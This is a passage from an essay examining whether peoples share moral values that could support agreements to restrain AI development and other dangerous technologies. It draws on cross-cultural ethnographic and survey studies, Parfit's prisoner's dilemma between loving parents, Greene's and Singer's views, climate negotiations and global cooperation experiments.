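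Humanists have several answers. The simplest is that nobody knows whether an AI that replaced humanity would feel anything, and if it did not, Faggella's flame would go out. Even if it did, its happiness would not entitle anyone to sacrifice billions of living people without their consent. Comparing the AI to humanity's children does not justify the sacrifice either, because parents who expect their children to outlive them do not expect to be killed by them.

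Samuel argues that value is always value to someone, and that human beings are valuable to themselves. This avoids having to prove that humans matter more from the point of view of the universe. But a nationalist could use the same argument to put his country before humanity. Humanists who want to avoid that need a reason to give priority to the species rather than the nation.

People who want to protect humanity also disagree about what they are protecting. Pope Leo XIV wrote of a duty to "remain profoundly human", and Samuel reads him as accepting technology that cures disease but not technology that augments the species. She objects that humans have always changed, and that even farming altered the shape of their jaws. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the older view "the naive version of humanism". A humanist who welcomes brain implants and one who abhors them could both sign a declaration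 to keep AI under human control, but they would be protecting somewhat different things.

### Living with lasting differences

Some critics of common values propose that people negotiate ways to live together without expecting their differences to disappear. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), the British philosopher John Gray calls this *modus vivendi*, Latin for "way of living". He argues that people need common institutions in which different ways of life can coexist, not common values, to live in peace. Herskovits similarly wanted the UN to recognise each people's traditions first and then define the duties that peoples owe one another.

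To manage dangerous technologies, two governments can set up a hotline or exchange inspectors without agreeing, or pretending to agree, about democracy. But such an arrangement may not last. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "negative contract" for an order that states accept only out of necessity. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, they warn that a state may leave such an order once it becomes powerful enough, as John Rawls expected of parties to a truce.

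Parties who want coexistence to last therefore need a reason to keep it even when they could win. Their own traditions may provide one. In an inscription that Sen quotes, Ashoka argued that a man who disparages other sects to glorify his own harms his own sect most severely. A believer could accept this out of loyalty to his own faith, without finding any merit in the others.

Gray himself accepted that some evils, such as genocide, are evils for everyone. Coexistence seems to need at least that much agreement, since its purpose is for all the parties to survive. A successionist who is content for humanity to disappear does not share that purpose. States will often restrain themselves just to survive, as when a nuclear war would destroy them all. But that motive would not be enough if a state had developed a deadly pathogen and a vaccine for its own citizens, and did not fear retaliation.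 To hold back, its leaders would have to believe that foreigners are entitled to live, which is a moral belief, though a much less demanding one than compassion for all humankind.

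## Do people everywhere hold the same values?

The cases Jesse Prinz collected, such as headhunting among the Ilongot, show that moral codes can differ sharply, but they do not show how much moral codes usually differ. Researchers have tried to measure this by studying descriptions of hundreds of societies and by surveying people in dozens of countries. Some find that people nearly everywhere approve of the same kinds of behaviour, while others find that national values have moved further apart since the 1980s.

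### Seven values in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested a theory that moral rules solve the problems people face when they try to cooperate. Drawing on the types of cooperation problem identified in game theory, they predicted that people in every culture would consider seven kinds of behaviour good: helping relatives, helping one's group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. A society that condemned any of them would count against the theory.

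They looked for such societies in the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, which are detailed accounts of how a people lives. They used a sample of 60 societies from six regions. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages of reliable material on each society, and a trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year. They searched for passages about ethics and norms and found 3,460 paragraphs, from works published between 1704 and 2009.

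Two of the authors read every paragraph and recorded whether the people it described considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad. They counted words such as "duty" or "virtuous" as approval, and also a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights". A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then reviewed the 1,426 paragraphs the authors had judged relevant. All three discussed their differences until they agreed.

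Of the 962 moral judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly, because it showed that he was not afraid of his victims. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property.

| Behaviour | Societies where coders found approval (of 60) | Coders' initial agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 0.75 |
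| Helping relatives | 47 | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 0.47 |
| Repaying favours and injuries | 43 | 0.66 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 0.56 |
| Being brave | 32 | 0.65 |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 9 | 0.14 |

In the last column, 0 is the agreement that chance alone would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on fairness was low because the third coder counted ordinary sharing, while Curry and colleagues wanted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. The low count for fairness is therefore due in large part to a strict definition, but it also depends on what ethnographers recorded. Coders found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, so Curry and colleagues think their figures are probably too low.

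The near-unanimous judgements deserve more caution, because "loyalty" is already a word of praise, and a coder who treats it as approval will seldom find loyalty condemned. But one coder never saw approval where another saw disapproval. They disagreed only about whether a paragraph expressed approval at all. The authors also say that they saw no society that was openly indifferent to one of the behaviours, and that they would have noticed one.

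The categories are also very broad. Nearly every society respected property, but societies differed over who could own what, and some allowed slavery. A society could raid its neighbours and still count as respecting property and helping its group, because the coders' instructions described respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least" and listed going to war to defend one's group among their examples of helping it.

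Two of the gaps matter even more for anyone who hopes to build an agreement on shared values. Hans Küng put non-violence first among the four commitments in his 1993 global ethic, but it is not one of the seven behaviours. Truthfulness, another of his commitments, came up in the ethnographies, but the researchers did not test it. The closest match to his golden rule is reciprocity, but in this study that includes revenge, which repays people for harm they have done and is not what Küng had in mind. In a separate sample that Curry and colleagues cite, 48 of 80 societies prescribed revenge.

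The researchers also could not measure how societies ranked values. They recorded whether a value was present, but not how strongly people held it or what they did when two values conflicted. From their reading, they got the impression that societies ranked the same values differently. Some seemed to put family above group, while others did the reverse. In some places the duty to take revenge was overwhelming, while in others it gave way to keeping the peace.

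### What the critics said

*Current Anthropology* published the study with comments from other scholars. The economist Herbert Gintis welcomed it as support for his own work on the evolution of cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom called the data original and important but did not see what could refute the theory. He pointed to utilitarian friends who thought that family ties carry no special moral weight, and to anarchists who rejected deference to superiors. The authors replied that they had looked for whole societies with such views and found none, which suggests that Bloom's friends are outliers.

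Bloom also argued that morality covers much more than cooperation. People everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, and any community would condemn a stranger who punches someone in the face. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* makes a related criticism, that the theory neglects the role of disgust in moral reactions.

The authors answered that people judge harm by whether it helps or hinders cooperation, so people condemn assault but approve of punishment and self-defence. The authors expect people to see harm as morally neutral in some conflicts between groups, on the principle that "all's fair in love and war". If they are right, a general could hold all seven values and see nothing wrong with aiming missiles at a rival's cities.

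Two other psychologists, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, pointed out that people tend to favour whichever version of a moral rule benefits them. In one experiment, two players earned a sum of money, but the first did three times as much work. The first player thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, and the second thought it fairer to split it equally. Countries negotiating a limit on AI development could reach the same impasse, with the leading country wanting limits in proportion to past investment and the others wanting equal ones. In reply, the authors accepted that morals are partly self-serving, and said their theory predicts this because it treats morals as strategies for cooperation, not as altruism.

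The philosopher David Wong focused on conflicts between values. Confucius wanted a son to cover up his father's theft, but the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both answers come from the same tradition, so people who agree that family and justice are good can still disagree about which should come first. Wong doubted that every serious conflict of this kind has a single correct solution. He expected societies to differ in how much weight they give to personal autonomy, to family and group, and to the welfare of humanity.

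### A machine count of 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used software to extend the survey to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each of the seven values and with their opposites, such as "clan" for family and "cowardly" for a lack of bravery. The software then counted these words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from the same archive. The results suggested that most of the values were present in most societies, with only small differences between regions and between ways of life such as herding and farming.

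The program was crude, however. When the researchers checked it against the earlier hand coding, it was right about whether a paragraph expressed a given value about 80 per cent of the time. But few paragraphs express any one value, so even a modest error rate produces many false positives. Of 2,436 paragraphs, 138 were about helping family. The program caught 110 of these and wrongly flagged 469 others, so about four in five of its flags were wrong. It detected fairness in 58 per cent of the original 60 societies, whereas human coders had found it in 15 per cent.

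Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably exaggerates by about as much in the new societies as in the old ones. If so, the true figures for the new societies should be close to those for the first 60. Their argument is reasonable but indirect. The program cannot distinguish approval from disapproval, so it would give the same score to a society that praised helping family and one that condemned it. Curry worked on both studies and both used the same archive, so the second is a less independent check than readers might assume from its larger number of societies.

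The researchers also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found a few apparent counter-examples. The !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting, and their heroes are healers. A writer on the Bedouin reported that stealing an enemy's cattle "is not robbery but an exploit to be proud of". On the Pacific island of Wogeo, when boys raided the gardens of another village, their relatives treated it as a good joke and proof of courage. Alfano and colleagues interpret the thefts as cases where bravery outweighs respect for property. The victims in both cases were also outsiders.

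### Forty years of surveys

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their beliefs since 1981. Some scholars expected globalisation to spread Western values everywhere, while the political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted new divisions along religious and civilisational lines. The survey lets researchers test these forecasts. By 2022 it had collected answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice, and 40 of its questions about values had appeared in all seven rounds.

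Researchers can check whether countries are growing apart on a question by scoring the answers from 0 to 1, averaging them for each country and measuring how widely the averages are scattered. If three countries average 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in an early survey round and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in a later one, the average of the three is still 0.5, but the scatter has tripled, so their values have diverged.

By this measure, national values diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. The seven questions with the sharpest divergence all concern how far individuals may depart from what their family or community expects. The scatter grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. The other three questions were about abortion, divorce and suicide.

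Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality for children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. More often, countries diverged because some changed faster than others in the same direction. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

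Rich Western countries account for most of the divergence. In Europe, richer countries tended to have more unusual values, but there was no clear link in Asia or Africa. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries grew more alike, and the link between geographic closeness and similar values was about twice as strong in the latest round as in the first. Countries with similar religions also tended to have similar values. This partly supports Huntington's view.

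The change was modest overall. Each country's average distance from the middle of the world's answers grew by about 0.003 per round on the scale from 0 to 1. The trend has also slowed. In the 33 countries with data from the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s, values moved further apart between the first two decades but showed no significant change after that. The divergence also appeared among countries that had taken part in at least five rounds, so new countries joining the survey do not fully explain it. But the 40 questions are far from a complete list of human values, and the samples may miss groups such as indigenous peoples.

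### Do people rank values alike?

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz studied rankings more directly in the early 1990s, when he asked students and teachers in 20 countries to rate the importance of 56 values. The supplement to *Is it good to cooperate?* reports that he considered several broad types of value close to universal, including benevolence (concern for the people one deals with regularly) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). But it also reports that benevolence, tradition and conformity mattered more in communal societies, while universalism and independence of thought mattered more in societies built on contracts between individuals.

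In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi found much the same average order of values among teachers in 56 countries and students in 54. Benevolence typically came first, with universalism and independence also near the top, and power was near the bottom. This supports Küng more strongly than the survey of 60 societies does, because it concerns what people put first and not just what they approve of. But it is still a ranking of what people say matters to them, and those who decide whether to build weapons may care more about power than teachers and students do.

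Studies that use dilemmas to make people choose between values have drawn much larger samples. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. About 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million decisions. Their strongest preferences were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. None of the nine preferences tested reversed when the researchers divided respondents by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion.

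The strength of these preferences varied by country, and the researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. But even a strong and widespread preference may not become a rule. A German government commission on automated driving had already concluded that cars should not choose victims by age, although most visitors to the website wanted to save the children.

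The website also offered three older puzzles about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. In the first, someone can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, someone can switch it onto a loop that leads back to the five, but it will hit one person on the loop, whose body will stop it. In the third, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81 per cent would sacrifice one person in the first case, 72 per cent in the second and 51 per cent in the third. Support for the sacrifice followed this order in all 42 countries.

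The percentages varied a good deal between countries, especially for the footbridge. People in China and Japan were much less willing to sacrifice anyone than Americans were. People were also less willing in countries where it is hard to replace friends, perhaps because endorsing a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy. The participants were volunteers, and roughly a third were young men with a college education, so participants from different countries may be more alike than the populations of those countries are.

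Later research has mostly confirmed the pattern. Karl Landsteiner Private University's *Moral dilemma is solved similarly worldwide* (2022) reports on a trolley study with more than 27,000 participants from over 45 countries. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* concludes that the order in which people rank the dilemmas appears to be universal, but how acceptable they find the sacrifices is not. It objects, however, that Awad and colleagues had no evidence for attributing the shared order to basic mental processes rather than cultural norms.

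People in two countries can rank actions in the same order and still make opposite decisions. Suppose that 60 per cent of people in one country and 40 per cent in another would push the man off the footbridge. People in both countries think this is worse than diverting the trolley, but only the first has a majority in favour of pushing him. Governments could similarly agree on which AI projects are the most dangerous but disagree about how much danger justifies stopping one.

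### How both findings can be true

Curry and his colleagues asked whether people in a society consider a behaviour good at all, while the comparison of survey answers measures how far apart national averages are. Societies everywhere can share a value even as countries increasingly differ in how much importance they give it.

Respect for parents is part of one of the seven cooperative behaviours, and a coder reading about Australia and Pakistan would probably find approval of it in both. The World Values Survey instead asked people to choose up to five qualities that children should learn, so choosing obedience meant leaving out something else. Only 18 per cent of Australians chose it. The rest thought other qualities mattered more, which does not mean they approved of disobedience.

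The two kinds of research also cover different subjects. Many of the questions on which countries diverged most are about sex and death, subjects that Bloom said the cooperation theory could not explain. Kurzban and Jason Weeden found a similar contrast within the survey, according to the supplement to *Is it good to cooperate?* Differences between countries accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in people's answers about cooperative matters such as lying, but 22 per cent in their answers about sexual and reproductive matters such as homosexuality.

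Governments can ban engineered pathogens without agreeing about divorce, so the divergence in values need not prevent a treaty. It is a bigger problem for Küng's full programme, which includes equal rights for men and women. But the agreement that Curry and colleagues found is of limited help, because loyalty, bravery and respect for superiors are as useful in an arms race as in a campaign to end one.

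These findings make it hard to maintain that no moral values are common to all peoples. They fit better with Michael Walzer's view that peoples share only a thin morality. They do not show that countries would make the same sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe.

### Family, compassion and responsibility

Love of family has the best evidence of the three commitments that people most often call universal. Coders found approval of helping relatives in 47 of the 60 societies and disapproval in none. In another study, people in all 30 countries surveyed felt obligations to their relatives, though differences between countries accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in their answers.

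But societies that value helping one's family differ on what this permits or requires. The coders' examples included giving relatives preferential treatment, taking their side in a dispute and avenging their deaths. In a separate sample of 168 societies, 90 considered it legitimate for a victim's family to take vengeance, and 38 of these considered it a duty. Helping one's family can also conflict with helping one's group, which accounted for half of the 18 clashes between values that Curry and colleagues noted in the ethnographies.

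Compassion is harder to assess. Curry and colleagues did not give it a category because they think "care" combines kinds of help with different origins. The ethnographies contained plenty of praise for generosity, but the coders often could not tell whether it meant generosity toward relatives, friends, members of the group or people in general. We would need to know this to judge whether compassion could restrain a nuclear power.

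Questionnaires give some idea of how much people value caring for others and avoiding harm. When researchers compared about 105,000 Westerners with about 2,300 people from South, East and South-East Asia, the two groups' concern about care and harm differed by less than 0.04 of a standard deviation, which is negligible. Schwartz's rankings of values are more informative because they separate concern for people close to the respondent from concern for everyone. People usually put both near the top but rank concern for those close to them higher.

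Valuing compassion may also do less for cooperation than its advocates expect. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* reports that a society's emphasis on tolerance predicts its level of cooperation better than its emphasis on unselfishness does. The researchers do not yet know why. If tolerance matters more for cooperation, the survey results are a little more worrying, because countries have diverged most on tolerance.

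Responsibility appears in all the recent declarations on AI, but it has the thinnest evidence of being a shared value. In the study of 60 societies, it came up mainly as answering for what other members of one's family or group had done. In the World Values Survey, the share of people in Hong Kong who called responsibility an important quality in a child rose from 19 per cent in 2000 to 52 per cent in 2021, while in Canada it fell from 53 to 47 per cent. The two places became much closer on this question while moving apart on homosexuality. But a parent who wants a responsible child may be thinking of homework rather than the duty to future generations that Hans Jonas had in mind.

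Older research on loyalty gives some indication of how far people's sense of obligation extends. Loyalty was at least moderate toward the local community in 77 of 83 societies, toward the wider society in 60 of 84, and within ethnic groups in only 45 of 86. These figures are not strictly comparable because the scales and samples differed, and none of them measured loyalty to humanity as a whole.

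## Can people share a morality and still defeat each other's aims?

Love of family is the best attested of the values people call universal, but people who share it have different aims, because each wants to benefit their own family. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people with such a morality can all follow it perfectly and still leave one another's families worse off.

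### Two parents and two governments

Parfit imagined two parents who cannot communicate. Each can save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater one. He gave no figures, but suppose each child faces 10 days of pain from one illness and 25 from another. Each parent has time to spare either their own child the 10 days or the other's child the 25.

| | Second parent helps own child | Second parent helps first parent's child |
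|---|---|---|
| First parent helps own child | Both children suffer 25 days | First parent's child suffers 0, second's suffers 35 |
| First parent helps second parent's child | First parent's child suffers 35, second's suffers 0 | Both children suffer 10 days |

Each of the two parents can spare their own child 10 days of suffering by putting that child first, whatever the other parent does. Most people think parents should favour their own children, so both parents do right by ordinary standards if they act this way. Yet their children then suffer 25 days each, when they would have suffered only 10 days each if both parents had put the other's child first.

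This is a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody is selfish. Parfit argued that such dilemmas arise when people give someone priority, whether themselves or others. He was replying to the view, sometimes put forward, that morality is the way out because moral people don't think only of themselves. If two prisoners leave the decision to their lawyers, and each lawyer puts their own client first, both clients do worse than if neither lawyer had.

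He thought cases with only two parents would be rare but cases with many people were common. In one of his examples, poor fishermen are exhausting the fish stock they depend on. Each can feed his children slightly better by not limiting his catch, whatever the others do. But if none of them limits his catch, all the children go much hungrier than they would if every fisherman did.

Most governments believe they should put their own citizens first, and Parfit thought that acting on this belief could make all their citizens worse off. Suppose each of two governments can deploy a military AI system that would save 10,000 of its own citizens over the coming decades and kill 25,000 people in the other country. Deploying the system is better for each government's own citizens, whatever the other government does. But if both deploy it, each country loses 15,000 more people than if neither did.

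Reinhold Niebuhr blamed the selfishness of nations on uncritical loyalty and weak sympathy for foreigners. Parfit's argument doesn't depend on uncritical loyalty. Even if the officials in this example were honest, well informed and ready to die for their fellow citizens, they would still deploy the system.

### Parfit's revision

Such results don't undermine a theory of self-interest, which is only about what is best for each individual, but Parfit thought they were a problem for morality because it is supposed to be about how we should all act. He proposed amending morality so that, where putting our own people first makes things worse for everyone's people, we should all ideally stop doing it. Since some people will not stop, each person has to stop only if enough others will.

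He defined "enough" as the smallest number of people who, by all holding back, would leave their own children better off than if nobody had. Suppose ten fishermen share a bay. When a fisherman limits his catch, his own children lose six meals a month, but the fish he leaves give every family, including his own, two more. If three fishermen hold back, each one's children gain six meals and lose six, but if four do, they gain eight and lose six. Under the amended morality, a fisherman should therefore hold back if he expects at least four to do so, counting himself.

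A father's love for his children would not be enough to make him limit his fishing, because they would get four more meals if he fished freely, however many others held back. Under the amendment, he should accept this loss because the group's restraint benefits all their children. Among people who accept the amendment, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

Parfit also argued that ordinary morality already points towards his amendment. If the two parents could talk, each could do best for their own child by promising to help the other's child in return for the same promise. Ordinary morality would then require them to keep their word. Governments can talk, so they can make such promises in treaties. But a government may doubt another's promise, whereas the parents' story assumes that both promises would be kept.

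Parfit allowed an exception for parental love. Suppose two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save one of their own or three of the other's. Loving parents may find it impossible to let their own child die, so they save two children between them when they could have saved six. Parfit thought parental love might be worth this loss. He did not extend the exception to governments, which he thought should be able to stop favouring their own citizens when this would be better for the citizens of every country.

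### Does ordinary morality need amending?

The American philosopher Robert Adams, in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), doubted that Parfit had found a fault in ordinary morality. He cited Arthur Kuflik, who had pointed out that most people already think the fishermen should agree on a limit. Most people also think it is unfair for a father to fish freely while enough others hold back, because his children then benefit at the expense of the others' children. Parfit conceded this point.

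Kuflik's objection is encouraging for anyone trying to restrain a dangerous technology. If he is right, officials already believe in doing their fair share, so they need evidence that others are doing theirs rather than a new and more impartial ethic.

Adams had a more damaging objection. Parfit's argument applies only where the people each of us favors would all be better off if nobody received priority. Adams thought that in most cases greater impartiality would benefit some people's families or clients and harm other people's. A government that expects to win an AI race safely may believe its citizens would do better in a race than under mutual restraint. If it is right, its loyalty to them is not self-defeating, and Parfit's argument gives it no reason to stop racing.

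Adams also considered it "implausibly romantic" to judge a morality by what would happen if everybody followed it perfectly, since nobody expects them to. This objection may count against Parfit's claim that ordinary morality is mistaken. But more of the two governments' citizens die whether or not philosophers call the morality behind those deaths a failure.

### Greene's tribes

Parfit's parents share a morality, but Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, begins *Moral Tribes* (2013) with four tribes of herders who live around a forest and follow different moralities. The eastern tribe allows every family the same number of sheep, while the western tribe allows larger families more. The northerners have private plots, and the southerners own both land and animals in common. When the forest burns down and grass grows in its place, all four tribes move in. The southerners declare the new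 pasture common property, and the northerners build walls across it. A quarrel over a stray sheep leads to a burned farmhouse and then to dozens of deaths.

Each tribe has rules that keep its members from being too selfish, and each fights partly because it thinks the others are acting unjustly. Greene argues that moral feelings evolved because cooperative groups did better than uncooperative ones. These feelings lead people to put "Us" ahead of both "Me" and "Them". Loyalty, gratitude and anger at cheats therefore help a group manage its own pasture but give it no guidance on what it owes other groups.

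Moral convictions, even shared ones, can make a settlement harder to reach. Greene cites a negotiation experiment in which people's biased ideas of fairness left everyone worse off, and quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger's remark that "little has been more pernicious in international politics than excessive righteousness". A negotiator who wants more for her country can trade one thing for another, but one who sees her country's share as a matter of justice may feel unable to give up any of it.

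Greene's remedy is a "metamorality", a higher-level morality that settles disputes between groups as ordinary morality settles disputes between individuals. His candidate is utilitarianism, which he calls "deep pragmatism". It holds that people should do whatever produces the most happiness, counting everyone's equally. He thinks people can trust their gut reactions in everyday dealings with their own group, but should switch to deliberate reasoning when groups disagree. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), Greene accepts that experience can make gut reactions wise, but points out that rival groups learn from different teachers, so their training may only deepen the disagreement.

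Critics have objected more to Greene's solution than to his account of the problem. Kraaijeveld and Sauer (2018), in *Metamorality without Moral Truth*, examine five objections and consider one serious. Greene says that we have no access to moral truth, if there is any, so groups must rely on values they share. He also dismisses feelings that conflict with utilitarianism on the grounds that they respond to morally irrelevant details. But if there is no moral truth, it is unclear what makes a detail morally irrelevant.

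The philosopher Thomas Nagel argues in *You Can't Learn About Morality from Brain Scans* that psychology cannot settle whether loyalty and individual rights belong among the foundations of morality. Greene admits that he spends money on his own children that would do more good for starving children elsewhere, and calls this hypocrisy. Nagel thinks a morality that treats love for one's own children as a mere human limitation may be "more, or perhaps less, than human". He would prefer one that combines personal loyalties with impartial concern.

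The more practical problem is why rival powers would adopt the metamorality. Kraaijeveld and Sauer concede that groups may refuse to give up the values that give their lives meaning, and that the deepest conflicts are usually about those values. Greene replies that he is addressing people who care at least a little about the serious suffering of others, which would include most governments. But even governments that accepted his principle could disagree about what it required. As a schoolboy debater, Greene based every case on utilitarianism, whichever side the organisers gave him, and picked the evidence to suit. Bill Joy and Max More could likewise each have claimed that his own policy would produce more happiness.

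### Singer's widening circle

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer has more faith in reasoning. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he argues that altruism began as an inherited drive to protect relatives and neighbours but has grown into an ethic that people consciously choose. A person who defends his conduct to his neighbours has to offer reasons they can accept, and they won't accept that it benefits him. Once he admits that his interests count no more than theirs, others can ask him why his neighbours' interests should count more than a foreigner's.

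Singer applies this to patriotism in *Outsiders*. Many people in the past found it obvious that they owed more to members of their own race or religion. Few ethicists now think the strength of this feeling justified it, and Singer concludes that an equally strong feeling about fellow citizens also needs a justification beyond its strength. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, he writes that few students dispute that people should save strangers' lives when doing so requires little sacrifice.

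If Singer is right, the two parents can escape their dilemma without a promise. A parent who gives the other's child a weight of *w* will help that child when 25*w* is greater than 10, that is, when *w* is above two-fifths. The same threshold holds for the governments with military AI because the numbers have the same proportions.

This gives a reply to Greene, because moral feelings that evolved for one purpose can still lead people to other ends once they reason. Greene accepts this, and compares generosity to distant strangers with birth control, which people invented with brains that evolved to help them have more offspring. But Singer's students agreed to a principle about small sacrifices, and a government that gives up a weapon may think it is risking its country's survival. As with compassion between rival states, both sides would also have to widen their circles of concern. Experiments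 on group favouritism can test how far people extend it.

### When one danger threatens every family

In Parfit's case, a parent who protects one child leaves the other worse off. Suppose instead that the two families live below a cracked dam. If it bursts, both children will suffer for 100 days. The families can repair it only by working together, which will put each child through 10 days of hardship. Even a parent who cares only about their own child wants the dam to hold, so the same kind of love now gives both parents the same aim.

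Distrust can still stop the repair. If one family works and the other stays at home, the first family's child suffers both the 10 days of hardship and the 100 days after the flood. This is an assurance game, but it requires very little trust, because joining in is the better choice for each parent who thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that the other will too.

Free riding becomes a problem when a job can be done without everyone's help. If a hundred families live below the dam and eighty could repair it, each may hope that the others will do the work. Parfit's fishermen also face a common danger, the loss of their fish, but love for their children still gives each a reason to overfish. A shared danger therefore keeps family loyalty from undermining the common effort only if each family would lose more by not helping than it would save.

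For a dangerous technology, this depends on whether leaders believe that a disaster would harm their own people too. A state that has engineered a pathogen and vaccinated its citizens against it does not share the danger with its neighbours, and neither does one that expects to control a superintelligence after winning the race to build it.

They must also believe that their own project adds enough danger to outweigh its benefits. Suppose that a country of 100 million people expects an AI project to save 10,000 of its citizens. If the project adds a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected loss at home is also 10,000 lives. A government that cares only about its own citizens has reason to stop if the risk is higher than that. At any lower risk, the project still looks worthwhile to that government, even though it endangers billions of people abroad.

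Restraint must also make a difference. A government that expects a rival to build the same technology anyway may think its own project adds little risk. It may even think the project reduces the risk, if it trusts its own engineers to be more careful and wants them to finish first. So each government needs to know that the others see the danger, and that they know it sees the danger too. A leader who privately fears superintelligence but thinks her rival regards it as a prize will expect him to race.

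Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it, so it would easily meet the first two conditions. The AI race as Donald Trump describes it, in which the winner gains everything, would not meet them. If leaders came to share Yudkowsky and Soares's view, they could agree to stop without sacrificing anyone at home. As Adams observes, nobody can reasonably feel betrayed by their protectors when everyone gains more from cooperation than from unrestrained competition.

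### Who owes what

People can agree that someone must act and still disagree about how much each should do. In the 1992 UN climate convention, for example, nearly every government accepted that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", but they have argued ever since about how those responsibilities should differ.

The United States has emitted more carbon dioxide than any other country since industrialisation began, while China now emits the most each year. India emits a large amount in total but far less per person than either. A government can therefore divide the work of cutting emissions by past emissions, present emissions, population or wealth, and give a respectable moral reason for each. For example, people should clean up the mess they made, but it also seems fair that those who can best afford to help should do more.

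Suppose two countries need to cut their emissions by 100 units between them. The first caused 70 per cent of past emissions but only 40 per cent of present ones. It thinks the cuts should be divided according to present emissions, so it cuts 40 units. The second thinks they should be divided according to past emissions, so it cuts 30. Each has done its full duty as it sees it, but together they are still 30 units short. Better verification would only confirm that each had done what it said it would.

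Real negotiations have followed a similar pattern. In 1997 the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set commitments for the United States but not for developing countries. Developing countries replied that rich countries had caused most of the problem. At the climate talks in Baku in 2024, rich countries agreed to lead in raising at least $300 billion a year for poorer ones by 2035. Many poorer countries, which had asked for $1.3 trillion a year, called this an insult.

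A limit on AI would raise the same questions. The leading country could appeal to responsibility by saying it was giving up the most, and the others could appeal to it by replying that the leader had created the danger.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the dispute by letting each country set its own contribution. Almost every country joined, but their combined pledges have never been enough to meet the agreement's temperature goals. Even inadequate cuts in emissions reduce warming somewhat, but with an engineered pathogen, one laboratory that believes it has already done its share could cause a disaster.

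## Do people cooperate with strangers in other countries?

Peter Singer expected people who reason about morality to widen their concern from neighbours to foreigners. Economists and psychologists have tested how far people's concern already reaches by letting them share money with strangers abroad.

### A pool for the neighbourhood and a pool for the world

Nancy Buchan, who studies international business at the University of South Carolina, led the best-known of these experiments. *Globalization and human cooperation* (2009) reports the first results. Buchan and her colleagues recruited about 200 adults in each of six countries: Iran, South Africa, Argentina, Russia, Italy and the United States. They set quotas for age, sex and social status, so their participants were more varied than the students who take part in most such experiments.

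Each participant received ten tokens, each worth the local equivalent of 50 US cents, and divided them among three envelopes. Participants kept whatever they put in the "Personal" envelope. The researchers doubled the tokens in the "Local" envelope and shared them equally among the participant and three people from the same area. They tripled the tokens in the "World" envelope and shared them among those four people and eight others in two unnamed foreign countries.

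| Envelope for one token | Giver receives | Each of 3 neighbours receives | Each of 8 foreigners receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Local | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| World | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 |

Each participant would leave with 10 tokens if everyone kept theirs, and with 30 if everyone gave them all to the world pool. But whatever the others did, a participant earned most by giving nothing. Moving a token from the local pool to the world pool also reduced each neighbour's earnings by a quarter of a token.

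People gave more to the world pool in countries with closer economic, social and political ties to the rest of the world. Within countries, people who took part more often in international networks, for example by emailing people abroad, also gave more. Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer found in *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* (2018) that these people were more generous overall, rather than giving less to their neighbours to give more to the world.

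It is hard to tell whether contact with foreigners made participants more generous, because the researchers could not choose how globalised each participant's life was. *Wealth-relative effects in cooperation games* offers another explanation, that people in globalised countries cooperate more because they are richer. Participants risked between a tenth and half of a day's pay, and the same tokens probably meant more to people in poorer countries.

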